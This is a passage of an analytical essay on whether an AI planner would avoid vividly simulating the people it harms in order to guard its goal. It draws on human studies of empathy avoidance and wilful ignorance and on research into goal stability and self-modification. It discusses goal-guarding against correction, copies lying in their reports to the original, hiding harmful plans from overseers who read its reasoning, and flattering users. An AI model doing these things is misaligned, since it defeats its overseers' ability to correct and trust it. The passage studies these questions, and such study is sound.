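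In *Out of Sight or Out of Mind?*, Spurlino (2022) separated these two explanations with an online experiment on New York University students. Half the students wrote messages asking for donations to a COVID-19 relief fund. The other 62 decided how much of $10 to give. In one round, these donors chose whether the message writer would see their gift. In the next, nobody would see their gift, and they chose whether to read the writer's message. 48% of donors chose not to be seen, but only 21% chose not to read the message.

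Spurlino had set out a formal model of why people would avoid the message. A donor starts with *w* units of money and gives away *g*. Her ordinary generosity is α, and the message tempts her to act as if it were γ, which is higher. Her utility is:

Without the message: *w* − *g* + α ln *g*

With the message: *w* − *g* + α ln *g* − [(*w* − γ + γ ln γ) − (*w* − *g* + γ ln *g*)]

The part in square brackets is the utility she loses by resisting temptation. Suppose she has 100 units, α is 20 and γ is 60. Without the message she gives 20 and has a utility of about 139.9. With the message she compromises and gives 40, which is worth 133.8 by her ordinary preferences, and resisting the urge to give more takes away another 4.3. She should therefore avoid the message whenever she can do so without losing anything. This is a simple case of the avoidance argument, since she judges the message's effect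 by the preferences she had before she read it.

Most donors did not behave this way, although appeals to empathy seem to have increased giving. Donors who saw a message that independent raters classed as an appeal to empathy gave $5.50 on average, compared with $2.90 for donors who saw other messages. Spurlino suggests that people may not have foreseen the effect, may have enjoyed feeling generous or may have been curious. The small stakes may also have mattered. No one could lose more than $10, and in the earlier experiment people avoided a moving appeal mainly when helping demanded a lot of them.

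### Holding back feelings

People can also look at suffering and keep themselves from feeling much about it. Cameron and Payne, in *Escaping Affect* (2011), had 120 students read about either one or eight children from Darfur, with photos, names and ages. Half the students expected to be asked how much they would donate. Only these students felt less compassion for eight children than for one.

Material cost is a better explanation than effort. Students in a preliminary study rated helping eight children as more expensive than helping one, whereas the prospect of a donation didn't make eight children harder to imagine. In later experiments, compassion dropped only among people who were good at controlling their emotions or had been told to control them. Moment-by-moment ratings suggested that these people kept the stronger feeling from arising. They had read the facts about the children but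 limited the emotional effect, much as the paperclip system would try to limit the effect of its simulation by running it in isolation.

Distress has better support in other studies. Zaki's *Empathy* (2014) describes an experiment in which Mark Pancer left an unattended charity table in a busy university walkway. Passersby kept further away when the table displayed a picture of a suffering child than when it displayed a picture of a healthy child. They had nobody to refuse, so social pressure is an unlikely explanation, although some may have feared that the picture would make them give. The University of Iowa's *Study finds empathy related to anticipated emotional effort* describes a study in which participants read about a homeless man who was either ill or addicted to drugs. They expected helping the addicted man to be more emotionally exhausting, which partly explained why they attributed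 fewer human traits to him.

Zaki also argues that people avoid empathy when it would interfere with competition, which is closer to protecting an aim. Batson gives war as an example. He thinks that someone who accepts an enemy's humanity is well on the way to "placing some intrinsic value on his welfare", and that this is a major reason people dehumanize their enemies. If he is right, a soldier who refuses to picture an enemy's family would be avoiding a new final goal, as the paperclip system might. But this is Batson's interpretation, and the soldier may simply not want to feel like a murderer.

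Doctors hold back empathy for a different reason, which is to stay able to treat their patients. Zaki cites brain studies in which doctors responded less than other people to the sight of needles piercing skin, and suggests that constant empathy could make it impossible to cut into a patient. A surgeon who shared her patient's pain would still want him to recover, but her hand might shake.

### Not wanting to know

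People also turn down plain facts about how their choices affect others. In a typical experiment, based on one that Jason Dana and colleagues published in 2007, a participant can take $6 or $5 for herself. One choice leaves a stranger with $5 and the other leaves the stranger with $1. The participant isn't told which is which, but she can find out for free by clicking a button.

A 2023 meta-analysis by Linh Vu and colleagues, *Ignorance by Choice*, combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in experiments like this. About 40% of participants chose not to learn the consequences of their decisions. People made altruistic choices 15.6 percentage points less often when they could remain ignorant than when the experimenters told them the consequences.

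Clicking a button takes almost no effort, and the facts are too dry to be very upsetting. A participant also loses no money by clicking, because she may still take the $6 after learning that it means $1 for the stranger. Vu and colleagues think many people want an excuse to be selfish without seeing themselves as selfish. A participant would want that excuse only if she already cared about the stranger or about being a decent person. If she cared only about money, she would have no reason to mind what she learned.

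Kaitlin Woolley and Jane Risen's *Closing Your Eyes to Follow Your Heart* (2018) came closer to showing that people protect a preference. In one study, people avoided learning how many calories were in a tempting dessert, although those who did learn used the information to decide whether to eat it. In others, participants could bet that a likable student would do badly or that a hurricane would strike a poor country. They could not lose money on these bets, but most people find such bets distasteful, and many participants avoided learning how much they could win.

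Woolley and Risen also varied when they offered the information. People avoided it more before deciding whether to take the bet, when it could still change their minds, than after turning the bet down, when it could only cause regret. If they only wanted to spare their feelings, they should have avoided it at least as much afterward. This is good evidence that people sometimes refuse information to protect a decision.

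But these people protect different things. The person looking at the dessert wants to eat it now and probably also wants to be healthy, so she protects an urge from one of her more settled aims by avoiding the calorie count. The person who refuses to learn the winnings is more like Gibbard's official, who stays honest by not picturing what bribes would buy. Of the two, only she is guarding something like a final goal, and even she might accept the bet and still find it distasteful.

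### Refusing to imagine a different morality

Readers who accept dragons and time travel often balk when a story presents something cruel as right. In an example from the philosopher Kendall Walton, a narrator states that a mother was right to kill her baby, because it was a girl. Philosophers call this reaction imaginative resistance, and Hume noticed something like it in the eighteenth century.

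Tamar Gendler argued in 2000 that readers could imagine a world where something they consider wrong is right, but are unwilling to. She thought they suspect the author of trying to change their moral views in real life, and refuse so that they won't be manipulated. If she is right, imaginative resistance is the human behavior most like goal-guarding, because readers are protecting their sense of right and wrong. Distress and expense are poor explanations, since the same readers enjoy novels full of murders and imagining is free.

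The main rival view is that readers *cannot* imagine what the story describes. Stephen Yablo described a story in which a character picks up a five-fingered maple leaf and the narrator calls it an oval. Readers resist imagining this too, although few have an emotional reason to. Gendler later gave inability a larger role in her account. Unwillingness may still be part of the explanation in moral cases, but we can't tell from the examples alone how large a part.

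Readers can also easily imagine a character who thinks that killing the baby was right, but they resist adopting that view themselves, even in imagination. The paperclip system might likewise represent the residents' concerns without adopting them.

### How far an AI would resemble people

Each of the four human reasons for avoiding vivid imagining may have a counterpart in an AI, so a factory-planning system that avoided vivid simulation might not be protecting its goal. Changing one factor at a time could show which reason applies.

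| Human reason | Possible counterpart in an AI | A change that would end the avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Saving computing time | Make the simulation free |
| Distress | A trained reluctance to produce upsetting text | Simulate the residents enjoying a new park |
| Material cost | Expecting to spend resources on the residents | Remove any chance to help these residents |
| Protecting an aim | Guarding its final goal | Make sure that the simulation cannot change the goal |

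Happy scenes would be especially informative about why a system avoided vivid simulation. If the system came to value the residents' enjoyment for its own sake, it would make fewer paperclips, just as it would if it came to care about their suffering. A system that was protecting its goal should therefore avoid vividly simulating children in a park if it expected the simulation to have this effect, whereas one that had only learned to turn down disturbing material should be willing to run it.

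The comparison between people and the paperclip system holds best for the general pattern of behavior. People can predict that a vivid experience will change how they act, judge that change by what they want beforehand, and choose a less vivid source of information. They also consider what they would lose by avoiding the experience, as the paperclip system would when it weighed a better forecast against the risk to its goal. The human evidence makes it plausible that an agent could do this without an elaborate theory of its own goals.

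The comparison holds less well for what people are protecting. The shopper who avoids the collector is already generous, and the participant who doesn't click the button probably already cares about being fair. Both avoid something that would make them *act* on a value they have. A pure paperclip maximizer has no concern for the residents that a simulation could make it act on. Unless the simulation could give it a new goal, it would have no more reason to avoid simulating them than a purely selfish shopper has to avoid the collector.

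People also expect most feelings to fade, so a student who avoids a moving appeal today may be glad to hear it next month, when nobody will ask for her time. An agent that expected a permanent change of goal would have reason to avoid such an appeal even then, so it might be more cautious than people are. The human studies can't confirm this, since they mostly involve small stakes and feelings that last minutes.

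People also care whether others are watching. Far more of Spurlino's donors avoided an audience than avoided a moving message, and much willful ignorance seems to be about keeping a good opinion of oneself. A paperclip maximizer has no self-image to protect. If its overseers could read its reasoning, it might still avoid leaving a detailed record of the harm it was about to cause, but it would be doing so to hide its plans, and the simulation would not put its goal at risk.

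A language model may resemble people more closely than a paperclip maximizer does. If it learned some concern for others in training and its operator then told it to put insured patients first, a vivid account of an uninsured patient could strengthen that existing concern. By avoiding the account, the model would keep one of its values from interfering with an assigned task, much as the shopper keeps her generosity from interfering with her budget. A model that wanted all the patients to do well might even share the surgeon's reason, declining to imagine one of them vividly because it expected to favor him unfairly over the others.

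## Whether an agent could foresee the change and contain it

People who avoid a moving appeal can usually guess how it would affect them because they have heard similar ones, but the paperclip system may never have simulated anyone vividly. Its surest way to learn whether simulating the man with asthma would change its goal is to run the simulation, and it would then discover any change only after it had happened.

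A system that tries to predict which simulations would change its goal needs only a reasonable estimate of the risk in the cases it actually faces. A critic could object that, by Rice's theorem, no single procedure can determine for every possible program whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. In *Against utilitarianism*, Gwern explains how a critic could use the theorem in the same way against the idea of an adviser who judges every possible life without error, and replies that no agent could meet such a standard.

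### Choosing without knowing what it will be like

The philosopher L. A. Paul doubts that people can always make such estimates. Paul's *Becoming a Vampire* (2014), the opening chapter of her book *Transformative Experience*, asks readers to imagine a single chance to become a vampire. All their friends have done it and love it, but insist that no human can understand what it is like. Paul argues that readers can't choose rationally by comparing what the two lives would be like, since they can't know what life as a vampire would be like. They can't simply trust their friends either, because their friends now have the preferences of vampires.

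Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if someone can learn what it is like only by having it. Paul's everyday example is the taste of durian, a pungent Southeast Asian fruit. An experience is personally transformative if it changes who someone is, for instance by replacing their core preferences. Having a first child can be transformative in both ways, and so can getting a cochlear implant after a lifetime of deafness.

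If vivid simulation is like this, the paperclip system can't know what the man's sleepless night is like before simulating it. It may therefore be unable to tell whether it would still want only paperclips afterwards.

But the system has an easier question to answer than the would-be vampire. She wants to know how good her new life would be for her, which depends on what it would be like. The system values outcomes only for the paperclips they contain, so it needs to know how likely the simulation is to change its goal and what it would do afterwards. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, distinguish not knowing what an experience is like from not knowing which of several experiences one will have. Someone unsure whether she will walk home in the rain still knows what rain is like. Decision theory is designed to handle this second kind of uncertainty, and the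 system's uncertainty about its future goal seems to be of that kind.

Paul advises choosing according to whether one wants to discover who one will become. This may help a person who is undecided about having children. A pure paperclip maximizer has no such curiosity, so it would have to estimate the risk instead.

### Predicting a change without undergoing it

The system could start with what others report. Dougherty and colleagues imagine a fairground attraction, the Mystery Closet, that gives people an experience they have never had before. All of the thousands of customers who have tried it greatly valued it. A newcomer does not know what happens in the closet but has excellent reason to go in. Likewise, people who have never taken heroin can use the testimony of those who have. Heroin is closer to the system's case because many users report that the drug took over what they wanted.

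Reports from others are less useful to an agent that might be unlike them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes an argument by Sarah Moss about childbirth. Suppose half of all people who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who may decline one can't assume her chance is 50%. The paperclip system has the same problem if the AIs that kept their goals were trained differently.

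The system could also watch what other AIs do. Dougherty and colleagues note that anyone can see that a dog racing around a beach is enjoying itself, without knowing what it is like to be a dog. If another factory planner simulates its neighbors and then keeps its filters on after those neighbors have moved away, its goal has probably changed, even if it reports otherwise.

A very cautious agent would need a lot of evidence of this kind. In the example of 10,000 factories, the system could accept only about a 1 in 80,000 risk of a changed goal. To be 95% confident from past cases alone that the risk was lower, it would need about 240,000 similar simulations with no changed goals. The first AI of its kind would have no such record. Dougherty and colleagues concede that sparse or conflicting evidence makes decisions like this hard, though they don't think novel experiences pose a special problem.

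Another method is to build up the simulation gradually. The philosopher Amy Kind suggests that someone with a good enough imagination could work up from knowing what babysitting is like to knowing what parenthood is like. Similarly, the paperclip system could simulate one minute of the man's night in rough outline, check whether its goal had changed, and then add detail.

Paul answers a similar suggestion about parenthood by saying that any earlier experience close enough to teach someone what being a parent is like would already have transformed them. Likewise, a sketch detailed enough to reveal the danger may already have changed the goal. Sketches help only if their effects grow gradually, so that the system can notice a slight shift and stop.

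A goal could also change too gradually for an agent to notice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a couple who smile at each other, then have coffee, then have dinner. No single step transforms either of them, but decades later both are very different people. An agent that compared its goal only with its goal at the previous check could find little difference each time, even if the goal eventually changed completely. To detect the change, it would need to keep a record of its original goal and compare its current goal with that record at every check.

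Checking for general warning signs would take even less work. The system might be wary of first-person accounts of suffering, or of material from anyone who would benefit if its goal changed. Suppose that 10 out of every 10,000 simulations would change its goal, and that the warning signs appear in 90% of these but also in 5% of the harmless ones. The system would avoid about 509 simulations, of which 500 were harmless, and would still run one that changed its goal. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how useful the forecasts from the 500 harmless simulations would have been.

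### A thought that gave no warning

Warning signs work only if dangerous thoughts look different from ordinary ones. Turner claims that a reflective agent would steer away from adversarial inputs, but a critic raised this problem in an online discussion, using the example of an AI trained to value diamonds. The trained AI cannot tell real diamonds from "liemonds", which are much easier to produce in bulk. The critic expects a good planner to discover liemonds because they offer a far higher score than diamonds could.

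The critic then gives the example of someone who cares about saving lives and considers helping people freeze their heads, so that a computer can one day run their minds in a pleasant simulated world. She thinks these uploaded people would count as alive, so the plan could save many lives. Everyone she had previously wanted to save had a living body with genes. Evolution shaped her concern for others without testing it on uploads, and from an evolutionary point of view the plan looks like a strange hack. Yet her ability to reflect on her own thinking didn't stop her from considering it.

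A defender repeated Turner's point that an AI that wants diamonds has no reason to look for ways to fool its own judgment. This reply works fairly well for uploading too. The woman was trying to save lives, not looking for a flaw in her values, and if uploads really are people, she has found a way to do it. Whether she made a mistake depends on whether she should be judged by evolution's "standard" or her own, and she has no reason to defer to evolution.

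The example counts more strongly against the idea that an agent could recognize such thoughts in advance. Uploading came up in the ordinary course of solving a problem, and she could judge whether it fitted her values only after thinking about it. Simulating the man with asthma might also look like routine planning. The critic doubted that a learned rule against plans that exploit flaws in the AI's values would work any better in new situations than the values themselves. That doubt seems right if the AI learned both from the same experience. An AI could then be mistaken, for the same reason, about what it values and about which thoughts would put those values at risk.

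### Small errors in an agent that can change itself

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines how much harm imperfect foresight would do. It extends Everitt and colleagues' model of self-modifying agents to agents that make small errors. At each step, the agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 and chooses the policy it will follow next. A reward one step later counts for a fraction γ of the same reward now, so the agent's total discounted reward from any point onwards is at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9.

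They compared agents that choose imperfectly with agents that choose perfectly but have slightly wrong knowledge. An agent of the first type may pick any course of action whose expected total is within ε of the best. They proved that if it can modify itself, its expected loss from step *t* onwards can be as large as:

min(ε/γ<sup>*t*−1</sup>, 1/(1 − γ))

and that this worst case is nearly attainable. For agents with slightly wrong knowledge, the limit on the loss doesn't grow at all. The table gives these limits when γ is 0.9.

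| Step | Choices up to 0.1 below the best | Utility function wrong by up to 0.01 per step | Predictions wrong by up to 1 percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.65 |
| 21 | 0.82 | 0.2 | 1.65 |
| 41 | 6.8 | 0.2 | 1.65 |
| 45 | 10 | 0.2 | 1.65 |

The imperfect chooser can end up losing everything because it discounts the future. Suppose it acts perfectly for 44 steps and then turns itself into an agent that earns nothing forever. Discounted to the first step, that loss lowers the total by less than 0.1, so the plan is nearly optimal by the agent's own standard at the start. With γ at 0.99 and an error of the same relative size, the collapse could come after about 460 steps. The loss still matters to anyone who cares about the later steps for their own sake, such as people relying on the agent to keep working.

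These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every such agent would decline like this. Their result is still a reason to worry about an agent that accepts a slight risk to its goal whenever the harm looks small and distant.

The more reassuring result, about wrong predictions, may not apply to the paperclip system. In the model, the agent selects its next policy by name, so it knows what it is turning into even if it is wrong about the world. The paperclip system might be wrong about what a simulation would turn it into. Tětek and colleagues also ask whether knowing its own limitations would make an agent more reluctant to modify itself. In their model, this knowledge wouldn't necessarily help, because the agent would make the same errors when reasoning about those limitations.

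### Keeping the simulation away from the goal

An agent that can't foresee a change may still be able to contain it. The most cautious method is never to represent the man as a person. The system could describe each resident with abstract figures, such as distance from the plant, hours of sleep lost and number of complaints, and predict protests from them. This protects its goal well, since nothing in the system represents what a bad night is like.

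It loses any information the figures leave out. A table of sleep and complaints won't show, for example, that the man also coaches a football team of dockworkers and could persuade them to stop unloading steel. The choice of words could also still have some influence. A column headed "hours of sleep lost" is hardly moving, but one headed "nights spent struggling to breathe" might affect a language model quite differently while recording much the same facts.

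Unlike Paul's would-be vampire, a software agent can copy itself and see how the copy reacts to the vivid simulation. If the copy is identical and receives the same input, its reaction is much better evidence of how the original would react than reports from other AIs are. The original can offer the copy choices between paperclips and the residents' welfare and see which it picks, though a copy that had come to care about the residents might pretend otherwise.

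The original can then ask for a very limited report, such as the date when the residents will block the road. A date within the next year carries fewer than nine bits of information, far too little to convey what it is like to be the man. So the original's goal should be safe, even if the copy's is not.

But the copy could still influence what the original does. A copy that had come to care about the residents could find that the blockade was a year away but report that it was a month away. As in the earlier example of a planner with a fixed utility function, the original would then install the filters. It would make 104 million paperclips instead of 110 million, while still wanting only paperclips. Asking several copies wouldn't help if they all came to care about the residents and told the same lie. The original could test them on towns where it already knew what had happened, but this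 would work only if the copies couldn't tell the tests from the real case.

The system might instead run the simulation openly but decide beforehand what its later self may count as a reason to revise its goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian socialist who will inherit a fortune and fears that he will then lose his ideals. He tells his wife that if this happens, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In Parfit's full version, he also signs a document that will give his land to the peasants. He can revoke it only with his wife's consent, and he asks her to promise never to consent.

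The paperclip system could similarly require that any reason for changing its plans also convince a copy that hasn't run the simulation. This wouldn't stop its goal from changing, but it would limit what the changed system could do. However, the rule would also block good reasons that nobody could appreciate without the simulation, or that the system failed to anticipate when it wrote the rule.

A rule like this needs someone unaffected by the change to enforce it. The Russian has his wife to do this, and the system has the unchanged copy, but the changed system could try to persuade the copy. It might present only true facts about the factory, selected to make fitting filters look like the best way to make paperclips. Every reason it gave would satisfy the rule, even though it had selected the facts out of its new concern for the residents.

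### What a report can carry

The difficulty of containment depends on what the simulation is for. If the system only needs to predict when the residents will block the road, a date is enough and containment is easy.

Other knowledge may come only through acquaintance, meaning direct experience. Paul uses Frank Jackson's example of Mary, a scientist who has read everything about color but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she sees a red fire engine, she learns what it is like to see red. If the paperclip system wanted this kind of knowledge about what its factory would do to the man, a report would not be enough, and containment would block the experience the simulation was meant to provide.

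A pure paperclip maximizer can usually rely on a copy's report instead of running the simulation itself. An AI that is unsure whether it already cares about the residents would lose more by doing this. The copy could report that it had come to care, which would be useful evidence, but the original might be unable to understand why the man's suffering seemed to matter. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science makes a similar point about durian, where hearing that it smells like dead rats doesn't tell people how they will value the taste.

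Acquaintance may also help with prediction. Paul describes part of what Mary gains as an ability to imagine red in new contexts. Similarly, someone who knows what the man's nights are like might be able to predict how he would respond to an apology, a cash payment or a visit from the factory's manager, whereas a report would include his responses only if somebody had asked about them.

The original could keep sending questions to the copy. Each answer might be as harmless as a date, but 10,000 answers could hold as much information as about 1,800 words of plain text, enough for a moving short story. Isolation protects the original less as the reports more closely match what the copy knows.

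Containment is harder if facts alone could change the goal. Suppose the system would come to care about the man on learning that he goes to bed each night afraid of dying. A report that mentioned this in one sentence would be as dangerous as the simulation, and leaving the sentence out might make the forecast wrong, because his fear could be the reason he joins the blockade. Containment works best if the information that predicts people's behavior is different from whatever would make the system care about them. The research on virtual reality suggests that the two can be separate in people, but it is unclear whether they would be in an AI.

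### The cost of not imagining

AI safety researchers have considered building a "behaviorist genie", an AI whose designers stop it from modeling minds in more detail than an approved list of models allows. Although the restriction would be meant to keep people safe, not to protect the AI's goal, the AI would give up much the same abilities as one that avoided vivid simulation. It might still be extremely good with materials and machines, but it would know little about human psychology, its programmers or even itself, which would make it much harder for it to learn what people want.

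The paperclip system would lose most in its dealings with people. It has to negotiate with landowners, keep its workers from leaving and guess what a regulator will tolerate. Past records may be enough for familiar situations, but they help least when people face something new.

An agent that doesn't imagine people may also fail to notice what it is missing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Nomy Arpaly blames many bad predictions on details that never occur to anyone. Few people have considered, for example, that if a giraffe drank hot coffee, the coffee would be cold by the time it reached the stomach. Arpaly adds that people often overestimate their imaginations and so reject testimony that would correct them, as when a family refuses to believe a depressed relative's account of the illness. A system with a crude model of the residents might dismiss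 their complaints in the same way and be surprised by the blockade.

An agent with rivals would lose more by being cautious than an agent without them. In the factory example, a system that simulated openly and kept its goal made 10% more paperclips than one that relied on statistics. If the two systems competed from an equal start, and this advantage let the first grow 10% more in each round of building, it would be more than twice the size of the second after eight rounds. The cautious system would keep its goal but might lose the land and steel it needed to pursue it.

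## What avoidance means for the stability of goals under reflection

An agent that never vividly simulates anyone may keep its goal for a long time, but this doesn't show that the goal is stable. A goal can last because the agent never encounters anything that could change it, because the goal survives such encounters, or because the agent foresees the change and avoids the experience that would cause it.

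### Three ways to keep a goal

Suppose three companies each use a planning AI that has wanted only paperclips for five years. The *sheltered* system works from tables and has never encountered a vivid account of anyone's life. The *tested* system has simulated hundreds of residents in detail and still wants only paperclips. The *avoiding* system predicts that such a simulation would make it care about the residents, so it never runs one. All three make the same number of paperclips and say they want paperclips.

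Then a clerk at each company accidentally uploads the audio diary of a man with asthma along with the month's steel invoices, and each system processes it before finding out what it is. The tested system carries on as before. If the avoiding system's prediction was right, it starts giving up paperclips to help the man. Nobody could have known what the sheltered system would do, because neither it nor anyone else had a reason to predict it.

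A goal is stable under reflection if it survives the agent's own thorough examination of it. A system that avoids simulation has examined its goal and decided to keep it, but it did so because it expected the goal not to survive a fuller examination. Whether its goal is unstable therefore depends on whether a thorough examination includes vivid simulation, as Williams and Brandt would say, or whether the simulation is more like brain surgery, which could change a goal without the agent examining it.

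Language models can also appear to have the same values but differ in how easily they lose them. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compared models that ended up with the same value preferences after different sequences of training. The researchers then tried to push each model towards an opposing group's answers, for example by telling it to disregard its earlier instructions. The models changed their answers at different rates. When the pressure did not change a model's weights, its resistance depended largely on the preference it acquired in its first stage of training.

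Asking a model the same question again may not expose such a difference. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) found that language models acting as judges gave very stable verdicts when researchers repeated a question, but would reverse them when challenged in conversation.

### Reflective and unreflective alignment

An AI is aligned if its goals are the ones its developers intended. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen et al., 2024) distinguishes *reflective* alignment, which is meant to survive the AI's reflection on its own values, from *unreflective* alignment, which is not. Most current training seems to aim at the unreflective kind. Developers who train a language model on human feedback claim that it behaves well more often and is harder to trick, but they don't usually claim that its values would stay the same after it thought about them for a year.

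Lucassen thinks unreflective alignment is probably the more promising aim. If an AI's values will survive any amount of reflection, its developers may be unable to change them later, so they have to get them exactly right. The drawback of unreflective alignment is that some thoughts would make the AI misaligned, so its developers have to prevent those thoughts, as the avoiding system does for itself.

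But a useful AI might seek those thoughts out. To complete long tasks, an AI has to know when to *step back*, which means giving up on an approach and returning to the goal behind it. If a steel supplier has refused a discount four times, the paperclip system should stop haggling and look for another supplier. An AI wastes time if it steps back only to confirm that it should carry on, and wastes effort if it keeps working on a plan it would have dropped after a moment's thought. Ideally, it would step back exactly when doing so would change its priorities, a condition Lucassen and colleagues call *counterfactual priority change*.

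Suppose an AI learns this rule from thousands of small tasks and then applies it to the goal of doing what its developers want. If reflecting on its values would lead it to drop that goal, then under the rule it should reflect.

The avoidance argument starts from the same prediction, that thinking about something would change what an agent pursues, and reaches the opposite conclusion. If the agent regards what it pursues as a means to something else, it should welcome the thought, because it may find a better means, but if it regards what it pursues as a final goal, it should avoid the thought. So an AI might question obedience to its developers if it saw obedience as a means, and protect that obedience if it saw it as a final goal. An AI whose goals are unclear could do either.

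Human behavior is some evidence against Lucassen's mechanism. People readily drop a failing approach to a small problem, yet many stay for years in careers they would leave if they thought about it. If AIs were similar, developers might find dangerous reflection fairly easy to prevent. A critic replied that careers rarely fail outright, whereas an AI doing very difficult research would fail often and so would often reconsider its broader aims. Lucassen accepted that this weakened the comparison, but thought it mainly meant developers would have more attempts at reflection to catch. Another suggestion was to train an AI to notice recent mistakes quickly and old ones slowly. It would then rarely question its basic goals, but developers would have to restart it whenever it got stuck on an old plan.

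The mechanism has two risk factors. The AI must tend to step back and reflect when doing so would change its priorities, and its preferences must be unstable enough for reflection to change them. Lucassen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for both factors and concluded that both increased with scale and capability.

The results on preferences were mixed, however. GPT-4 started with fewer preference cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but it removed all of them when asked, which meant changing some of its preferences. Both models are now several generations old, and making a few preferences consistent is very different from reconsidering a final goal.

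### Newer models that rewrite their own instructions

Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six newer models much more freedom. Each started with an empty system prompt. It could rewrite the prompt, test the new version in conversations, and then either adopt it or declare that it had finished. Stroganov ran the experiment 54 times, sometimes telling the model to make itself better or happier and sometimes giving it no goal.

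Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped on their own in all 18 runs, usually after a few revisions. GPT-4o stopped in only one of nine, and when Stroganov extended one of the other eight runs, it made 101 revisions without stopping. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in the prompts of all six models and lasted through the revisions, even in the longest run.

Many of the revisions hardly tested the values, even though the values may appear to have survived a great deal of reflection. Stroganov compared GPT-4o's answers under the old and new prompts for 20 of its revisions, and a blind judge could not reliably prefer either answer in any of the 20 cases. In one typical revision, GPT-4o mostly swapped adjectives but described the result as a remarkable evolution. *The Mirror Loop* (2025) similarly found that models evaluating their own reasoning without outside information mostly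 rephrased their earlier conclusions. Values that last through 100 rounds of such revision are more like the sheltered system's goal than the tested system's.

Stroganov also measured what the prompts stated, which may differ from how the models would behave. The models' descriptions of themselves were less stable than their stated values. When Stroganov asked for a happier version, GPT-4o in all three runs stopped describing itself as an AI, and Grok-4 once renamed itself Lumen.

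### An agent that asks why it has its goal

In *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025), the alignment researcher Seth Herd argues that language-model agents may start to question their goals without being asked to. He imagines an agent that has just finished comparing one product with its competitors. It asks itself why it was doing this and remembers that a user requested it. It might then hand over the results, or it might ask why it follows users' requests at all and find that it doesn't know.

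Developers train agents to question their subgoals, because an agent that misunderstands why it is doing something may do the wrong thing. Herd sees no clear boundary that would keep agents from also questioning their highest goals. Those goals are also unclear, since training stores them in a network's weights, where nobody can read them precisely.

Herd accepts a central point of the avoidance argument, that an agent gains nothing by questioning its top goal if the only result would be to change it. But an agent that doesn't fully understand its goal can pursue it better after finding out what it is. So the agent has a motive to discover its goal, and what it discovers might not be what its developers intended. If it can remember its conclusions, one such conclusion could redirect it permanently.

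A reader objected that an agent can reason about a goal without being able to change it. People can ask whether they want thirst to govern them, but they can't decide to stop being thirsty, and most hunger strikers still drink. Training may have built instruction-following into language models just as deeply. Herd answered that hunger strikers do adopt a goal that overrides the drive to eat, and some have died for it. He replaced much of his wording about "changing" goals with "reinterpreting" them, but still thinks a model could come to believe that its top goal was something entirely different.

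Reflection can both reveal something about an agent and change how it behaves. Suppose an agent that has always tried to do what users ask reflects and concludes that it really wants their approval. If its past choices fit approval better than obedience, it has discovered something about itself. But if it now flatters users when it would once have corrected them, its behavior has also changed, and users no longer have the same agent. An agent's decision about whether to reflect depends largely on whether it takes its present goal to be the one it states or the one its past choices fit.

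*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) compared the values implied by models' short answers to everyday dilemmas with those they expressed when arguing at length, and found only a weak correlation. Training the models to behave as intended made the two more consistent. An agent that reasoned at length about its goals might therefore describe them differently than its quick decisions would suggest.

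Developers could try to train this kind of reasoning away or monitor an agent's written thoughts for it. Herd doubts this would work for long, because the agent would have to be excellent at understanding every complicated system except itself.

### Whether agents come to have fixed goals

This matters less if capable agents never have a fixed final goal. One critic of the idea points out that humans became far more capable than other apes without one. People plan skillfully in many areas of life, but their goals change over time and they often welcome the change. The critic accepts that an agent with a fixed goal would guard it, but says this does not explain why training would produce such an agent.

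A defender of Yudkowsky's view replied that goals may start out unstable and become stable, because an agent with stable goals steers events more effectively. The defender compared an agent with changing goals to a woman who turns into a werewolf every full moon. The woman and the werewolf want different things and keep undoing each other's work. She might chain the werewolf up or find a cure, or the two might agree to become a single creature with a compromise goal. Both would be better off if the switching stopped, although each would prefer that its own goal survive.

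This reply gives a good reason to expect some pressure towards stable goals. But it affects only an agent that foresees its later goals, judges them by its present ones and has some way to constrain its later self. Southan, Ward and Semler deny that rationality requires judging later goals by present ones.

Others think learned values are more flexible than the werewolf story suggests, and that adopting a new value can sometimes serve an agent's existing ones. Someone who believes in being kind and not stealing may find that these values don't help her choose between charities. For such decisions, she might adopt a form of utilitarianism, the view that one should do whatever produces the most welfare, and adjust it wherever it clashed with her older values. An agent like this would look for changes compatible with its present values, so it wouldn't avoid every simulation that might change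 what it wants.

If goals do settle over time, it matters a great deal when an agent first simulates people vividly. An agent that does so while its goals are still unsettled may come to care about those people permanently, but one that has already settled on making paperclips would try to avoid developing that concern.

Herd describes how an agent might stabilize its goals. It notices that they compete for its time and that it could lose any of them, so it ranks them and tries to stop its later self from changing the ranking. Herd once hoped this would preserve the goals an AI had before it became very capable. He now thinks it probably won't by default, because an agent about to fix its priorities has a strong reason to examine them first. In a long conversation about its goals, Claude Opus 4.1 suggested, partly on its own initiative, preventing its future self from reinterpreting them.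 But this was a single conversation, and Herd had to prompt the model heavily to make it reason in depth.

### Different orders of reflection

*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines a broader version of the full-information accounts, in which what is valuable for someone depends on an idealized self who has reflected as well as learned. This is easy to apply to a paperclip maximizer whose goal is written in a known place, since one can give it more knowledge and check that the goal is still there. But most people's values are a tangle of desires, habits and intuitions. There are many ways to idealize such a person, and no separate fact about their values shows which is right.

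In one of Carlsmith's examples, an altruist learns that a novel regularly turns readers into egoists and would do the same to her. The novel contains no falsehoods or logical errors. If she reads it, she will believe that it opened her eyes, but now she considers it brainwashing. She is in the same position as the system that avoids simulation, except that she has no written goal to consult.

Carlsmith shares Loeb's worry that the order in which someone learns things could affect what she ends up valuing, even if she eventually learns everything.

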